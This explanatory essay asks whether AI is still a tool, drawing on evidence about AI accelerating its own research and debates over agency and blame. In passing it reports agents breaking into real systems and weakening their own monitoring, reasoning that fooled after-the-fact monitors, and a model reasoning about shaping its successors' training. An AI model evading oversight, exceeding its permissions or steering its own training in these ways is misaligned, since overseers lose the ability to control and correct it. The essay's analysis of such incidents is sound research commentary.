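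Reading an agent's explanations may not be enough either. Anthropic tested whether its automatic monitors would have caught the security incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But some that review the agent's written reasoning afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A busy person reading it could have made the same mistake.

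### Is AI speeding up its own development?

People have always used tools to make better tools, and a lathe can cut the parts for another lathe, so using AI to build AI does not by itself show that AI has stopped being a tool. The condition of stability is in more serious doubt if each model's outputs substantially change the next model, and if this happens faster with every generation. A user of one version may notice nothing, because its weights stay fixed, but the changes between versions make tests of an old model less informative about a new one.

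The strongest evidence of such a loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

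The estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main figure of 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the data understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

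A disagreement about Anthropic's earlier statements shows that a small difference can matter a lot. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

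Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot is a clean comparison of the two models, but it covers a single task with an easily measured result, so it does not show how much sooner a company would finish its next model.

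The amount of code written is a worse measure. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. Ten hours of work now take five hours plus five-eighths of an hour, so she is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, she would only be twice as fast. Kwa tried to estimate what a reported eightfold increase in code at Anthropic meant for its research. The answer depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of the other things research needs, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

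People's own estimates can be misleading for a similar reason. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. Someone may spend a morning using AI to finish ten small tasks that she wouldn't previously have thought worth doing. She has worked much faster than she could have without AI, but may have produced little more of value.

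By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

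A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but he may have been describing newer models than the report covered. Both statements could also be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI might do a growing share of the work while the overall pace of progress stays the same.

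The companies' results may also differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. Progress may not have accelerated elsewhere. People also still direct research at the companies that report the largest effects. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

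In all this work, models affect their successors mainly by helping people. In October 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, described a more direct way this could happen in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Trial-and-error training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model's actions during training influence how later versions behave. Apollo found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about this influence, without prompting, when deciding how to act. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

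The recommenders that Krueger and colleagues trained changed their readers without planning to. If GLM-5.3's reasoning affects its actions, the feedback is no longer just a side effect, because the model produces some outputs because of their expected effect on its successors. Developers could then no longer assume that training corrects a model as they intended. But the behaviour was occasional, and the Claude incidents are a reason to be cautious about treating a model's written reasoning as the cause of its actions. The finding is an early sign to watch, but it is much weaker evidence of instability than the measured speed-up at Anthropic.

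The table sets the main signs for each condition side by side.

| Condition, and what a tool would show | Signs against the comparison | Signs in its favour | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim:** people hand over short, specified tasks | Time horizon of about a working week; 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees; median Claude Code turn of 45 seconds | Most tests have clear goals, and a 50% success rate is far from reliable |
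| **Control:** nothing happens beyond what the user allowed | Agents entered real systems and weakened their own monitoring | Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents | Counts depend on how hard companies look and what they publish |
| **Checking:** users review the work in time | Experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions | People involved in 73% of actions; 0.8% irreversible | A person can approve an action without reviewing it |
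| **Stability:** earlier outputs do not change later behaviour | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI | No significant speed-up at Google; 88% of code changes needed people | Much of the evidence is redacted or concerns easily checked tasks |

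## What is the case for still calling AI a tool?

Many people still call AI a tool, even though they know that AI agents can work for hours and have sometimes broken into real companies' systems. Some argue that an AI system has no goals except those that people give it. Others fear that companies will escape blame if the public starts to think of software as an agent.

### Goals that come from people

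In 1960 Samuel argued that a machine's apparent intentions are really its programmer's. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, makes much the same argument about current AI. Rehak thinks that real agency requires an intention of one's own and a conscious decision that could have gone otherwise, whereas an AI system gets its purpose from outside. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time because its developers chose to build in some randomness. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the company that runs it adjusts it, which Rehak takes as further evidence that it is like a tool.

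Parts of the paper are badly out of date. Rehak thought language models might be useful for entertainment, artistic inspiration, help with programming and mass-produced spam, but agents now complete many paid freelance projects to a professional standard. The argument about goals, however, does not depend on AI being weak. A program could be better at accounting than any accountant and still do it only because somebody asked it to.

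However, the person who sets a goal may not control how it is pursued. In Rehak's own history of the word "autonomous", engineers first applied it to machines that had more freedom to choose the means, while people still set the goals and the rules. The print shop manager gave up that choice of means. She wanted a paper contract, and the agent committed her to two years.

In an essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, a hypothetical user asks an AI assistant to arrange a repair visit for an elderly neighbour. The neighbour changes her mind, so the user cancels, and the screen shows that the task has stopped. But a work order has already reached the contractor's system, and a reminder still goes out the next morning. All the purposes in this story, including the wish to cancel, come from people.

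The people who set the goals also leave some of them open. In its constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave, Anthropic tells it to use its "judgment" to resolve conflicts. Another Prindle Institute essay questions whether a system that can imitate moral judgement can also exercise it. Even if it can't, the model will still resolve the conflict in a way that neither Anthropic nor the user decided beforehand.

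Rehak's point about adjustment is sound for products, since a company can retrain a model that misbehaves. It is weaker for a single task, because the adjustment comes after the harm. Being open to correction also doesn't alone make something a tool, since employers correct their staff too.

The philosopher David Holtgrave makes a subtler argument in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025). He accepts that one could define agency so that AI has it, but asks what this would add to an explanation when a person can already account for the result. In his main example, a painter buys a robot that paints on command. Its pictures are often wrong at first, but she learns to give it more precise instructions and to predict what it will do with them. A bystander who watches the robot work says that the robot made the painting. The painter knows that she made it using the robot, and that any fault in it is a mistake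 in how she used her equipment.

Holtgrave concludes that people see a device as an agent when they lack practical knowledge of it. Someone who burns his hair with a toaster learns nothing by blaming the toaster's agency. Practical knowledge doesn't require understanding how a device works inside. Photographers, for example, learn by experiment what a camera will do without studying its physics. Practical knowledge doesn't require complete control either, since a person who throws dice intends a random result, and the Dadaists used chance to make art.

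This is a good description of an artist who generates fifty images and keeps one. But she sees each image before anyone else does, and a photographer's experience is useful because the camera behaves consistently. An agent's user often can't see its work before others do or rely on it to behave as it did before. The print shop's manager might know her agent's habits from twenty contracts and still not expect what it agrees to in the next one, with a new supplier.

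*More than a tool* (Vacura, 2025) contrasts neural networks with tools that skilled users stop noticing. A dentist feels the tooth at the tip of the probe rather than the probe in her hand. An experienced crane operator attends to the load rather than the levers, because the crane adds force but makes no decisions. Vacura argues that neural networks differ from these tools because they are partly autonomous, opaque and unpredictable. Even a user who is very skilled at writing prompts will not sense a two-year commitment through them the way the dentist feels the tooth through the probe.

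Holtgrave's argument also doesn't easily explain why AI surprises experts. Anthropic presumably knows its own models as well as anyone, yet it was surprised when Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems despite strong evidence that they were real. Holtgrave could reply that Anthropic must have lacked practical knowledge too. But if every surprise counts as user ignorance, the argument would classify any system as a tool, however it behaved.

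### Who takes the blame?

Many defenders of the word "tool" care most about what happens when people stop using it. Rehak complains that talk of agents diverts attention from the organisations that program, buy and deploy AI systems. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly argues that stories about superintelligent entities escaping human oversight misdirect public concern and get in the way of sensible law. Sinha was writing about September 2026, when a security incident and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had filled the news with warnings. The break-ins were real, so the public had reason to be concerned. But a company could exploit talk of agents to avoid responsibility. Air Canada came close to this, at least as the tribunal understood its defence, when it denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer.

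Joanna Bryson, who works on the ethics of technology, has long opposed treating machines as moral agents. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) explains why software cannot take the blame. The paper argues that organisations can hold people responsible because penalties deter them. A civil servant, for example, wants to keep her job and stay out of prison. A developer can program a system to respond to penalties too, but anyone with access to the system can remove that response or delete the memory of the penalty. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders once suggested censuring software agents by modifying or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this does not hold the software responsible, just as swatting a fly does not hold the fly responsible.

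If an office treats its software as the responsible party, responsibility is lost in what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink". They insist that using AI never makes this inevitable, because people design both the software and the office.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a harder problem, which he called a responsibility gap. A machine that learns may do something that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen or controlled, and then it seems unfair to blame either of them. In Schmitz and Bryson's terms, an ethics sink is a responsibility gap that people have hidden by blaming the machine.

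Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies automation, worried that the blame would fall on the nearest person. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. Schmitz and Bryson cite her warning about people who officially oversee an AI system but cannot control it. The junior doctor who signed MYCIN's prescription would be in this position if the patient died.

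Calling AI a tool would not protect that doctor, because the mere-tool claim would shift blame towards her, as the user, and away from the hospital and the people who wrote the rules. A company can escape blame by calling its AI a "tool" as easily as by calling it an "agent", as the comparison between Grok and a pen showed. The worry that companies will escape blame is a good reason not to blame the software, but it does not justify blaming the user instead.

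People can also hold makers responsible without calling their products tools. A dog's owner may have to pay for an unexpected bite, and an employer may have to pay for what an employee did at work, though nobody calls either a tool. A company that sells a learning system cannot foresee everything the system will do, but it can foresee that the system will sometimes do something unexpected. It also decides how thoroughly to test the system, which permissions to give it and whether to sell it. In the Workday case, the judge thought the company might be liable because it acted as the employers' agent, whereas the maker of a spreadsheet would not have been liable.

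This closes most of Matthias's gap, but not all of it. A company that tested its system very carefully might fairly have to compensate an accident victim without deserving moral blame, so people who want a culprit as well as compensation may not find one.

Schmitz and Bryson consider current AI too general and too independent for its use to count simply as tool use, and they call the choice between a tool and a moral subject a false dichotomy. They compare AI to the procedures and records of a bureaucracy, its "muscles, sinews, and ligaments", which affect what officials can do but bear no responsibility.

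They propose three rules for public offices. There should be clear and just lines of human accountability. Officials who work with an AI system should be able to verify that it is working correctly. And an office should not introduce AI where this would damage its legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

An official can follow the second rule without knowing how a neural network works. If a program marks where two documents disagree, she can read both and check whether it marked the right places. But reading takes time, so an office that gives her two hundred pairs of documents a day has made her a crumple zone, even if its rules require her to verify everything.

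The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Willison (2023), proposes replacing the term "AI" with "automation" and asking who is automating what and why, who benefits, who is harmed and who is accountable. Those questions work equally well for a spreadsheet and an AI agent.

### Control by institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a broader idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to treating AI as "a separate species", but they do not play down its importance, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Because their category already includes systems as unlike simple tools as the electricity grid, they can accept many of the differences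 between such tools and agents.

They deny that a technology takes control away from people just by becoming more capable. Organisations choose where to use AI and under what limits, and they have good reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One example they give is a program by the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases.

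In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now give institutions a larger role. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of its effects more than AI's capabilities do. They see institutions as an important source of stability, though in need of serious reform. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one of many defences they consider, and they say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They have not ruled out that AI could come to improve itself, and want evidence on the question. Their main opponents are technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle.

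In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous critic theahura (2026) has not yet heard any reason why AI could not do whatever people do, including managing other AI systems. A company that wanted to automate a job could pay people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next round of training. If this is right, AI could eventually take over supervising AI.

That reply works well against the view that managers are safe because their work is too difficult for a machine, but less well against the claim that people can choose to keep AI a tool. A hospital can keep a doctor in charge of a program that could work without her, and a legislature can require hospitals to do so. Proposals to build tool AI likewise ask designers to leave out abilities they could have included.

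Whether organisations will choose this way is much less certain. Hospitals have been cautious, but experienced users of Claude Code often let it act without asking for approval. No institution had to decide this, because each programmer could save time by changing a setting. Competition pushes companies in the same direction, as Branwen predicted. Kapoor and colleagues are right that people can still control AI through their institutions, but people may neglect to do so. The mere-tool claim also requires the effects to be simply the *user's* doing, and they are not if a hospital or a parliament makes the important choices.

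### Can anyone wield automation?

On 11 October 2026 Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, published the essay "'AI' is Not a Tool", in which he argued that language models are automation, not tools, because nobody can wield them. He had already criticized the technology in *Thanks AI!*, where he mocked an email of praise from Claude Haiku 4.5 that he said expressed an unfelt emotion "with no intention whatsoever".

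Huahai, a fellow programmer, replied the next day in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill* (2026). Huahai agrees with Hickey that people who hand over their work can lose chances to learn, for instance when they accept a summary instead of reading a paper. But Huahai thinks automation can be a feature of a tool. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions without the programmer directing each operation, and a spreadsheet recalculates totals automatically. People still wield both by choosing the inputs, examining the results and deciding what to do next.

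According to Huahai, Hickey had also claimed that using a language model involves no intention, feedback, direction or expertise. Huahai answers with the example of a programmer who asks a model to explain some unfamiliar code. She challenges the explanation, inspects the code herself, tests the change the model proposes, rejects it and asks again. The model may well be unpredictable, which makes it a worse tool, but it is still a tool, just as a saw that cuts crookedly is still a saw.

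Huahai is right that this programmer is in charge. Hickey's rule, as Huahai reports it, also seems too strict, since it would exclude compilers. But we can't infer much about agents from compilers and spreadsheets. A formula for adding up a column determines what the spreadsheet will do with any numbers, while a request for "the best terms" leaves most of the decisions to the agent. The programmer in the example also makes a decision after each reply, which an agent's user often does not.

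Huahai partly concedes this in the conclusion, arguing that what matters is whether someone uses the model skilfully or hands it work that she does not properly understand or supervise. These are two ways of using AI, and the same person can do both with the same model in one afternoon. This is enough to refute Hickey's claim that nobody can wield a language model, but not to establish that everyone who uses one is wielding it.

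Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction using an image from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person helped by a machine, like a human head on a tireless body. In a reverse centaur, the machine is the head and the person serves as its body. Huahai's programmer is a centaur, while a colleague who spends the day approving whatever an agent produces is closer to a reverse centaur. Huahai says the relevant question is what the person actually does, but an employer can largely determine that by setting a high enough quota.

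The term "AI" is vague as well. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to language models and to programs that predict protein shapes, transcribe speech, match faces and recommend films. "AI is a tool" and "AI is not a tool" are both too sweeping to be true of all of these.

### An environment

Margaryan, in an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, insists that AI is a tool, not an agent. She quotes the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who said that a machine can be a great tool but that "for this a person must be a spiritual being, a free spirit". His condition raises the awkward possibility that using the machine changes the person who is supposed to be in charge of it.

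In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and moral life, argues that AI is an environment. A person can put a tool down, but an environment surrounds her and changes how she perceives and judges things. He borrows the contrast from the social critic Ivan Illich, who came to think that the age of tools had given way to an age of systems, which nobody can stand outside. Sacasas therefore has little patience with the advice to use AI wisely. He thinks that AI changes careful users too, and that confidence in their own care may make things worse.

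Some of Sacasas's evidence is anecdotal, as he admits. A reader at a company of 600,000 people told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. Experiments support a more moderate claim. On X, the algorithm changed whom people followed, so its influence could outlast its use. But in the Turkish schools, the tutoring chatbot largely avoided harm, thanks in large part to care taken by the researchers rather than the pupils. Sacasas's own remedy, disciplined training of perception, also assumes that people can do something to protect themselves.

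Thinking of AI as an environment explains its effects on people who do not use it. A teacher who has never opened a chatbot still has to rethink take-home essays, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel have to read machine-written contributions from strangers. "Tool" emphasizes the user and "agent" emphasizes the system's own actions, so both words make these people easy to overlook. But "environment" can suggest something nobody made, like the weather, even though companies built AI and can change it.

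### A cultural and social technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, is useful because it sums up production conditions without requiring the buyer to know the details. But it can also leave out something important, such as the damage done by carbon emissions.

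A large model is likewise an incomplete summary of what people have written. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers, but sees only the machine, as a shopper sees only the price. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026). They point out that researchers with enough access to a model and its training text can trace some of its output back to particular authors.

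This helps explain harms that involve neither a careless user nor a misbehaving system. Suppose a thousand applicants for a job all ask the same model to improve their letters. Each letter gets better, and the weakest writers gain the most. But the letters also become more alike, so the employer learns less from them and may start to rely on something else, such as where applicants went to school. Every applicant used the model sensibly and the model did what they asked, yet some of them may be worse off than if nobody had used it.

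According to Farrell and colleagues, large models may make culture more uniform, but this is not inevitable. Developers train the models to do well on average, so the models tend to be least accurate in rare or new situations, which pushes culture towards sameness. But people could also set models with different perspectives to debate one another. The result depends partly on the institutions people build around the models. Print acquired editors and libel laws, and banking acquired deposit insurance, only after long efforts by people inside and outside those trades. The comparison also shows a conflict over money between those who produce information and those who distribute it, who need each other but want opposite prices.

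The weakness of this account is that it was written about models, not agents. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues argued that language models were no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, though they allowed that other systems might one day be. AI agents have signed contracts and broken into companies, which no card catalogue has done. The comparison with bureaucracy fits agents better than the one with libraries, because a bureaucracy can also sign contracts and exceed its powers. But few people would call a bureaucracy a tool of the people it serves.
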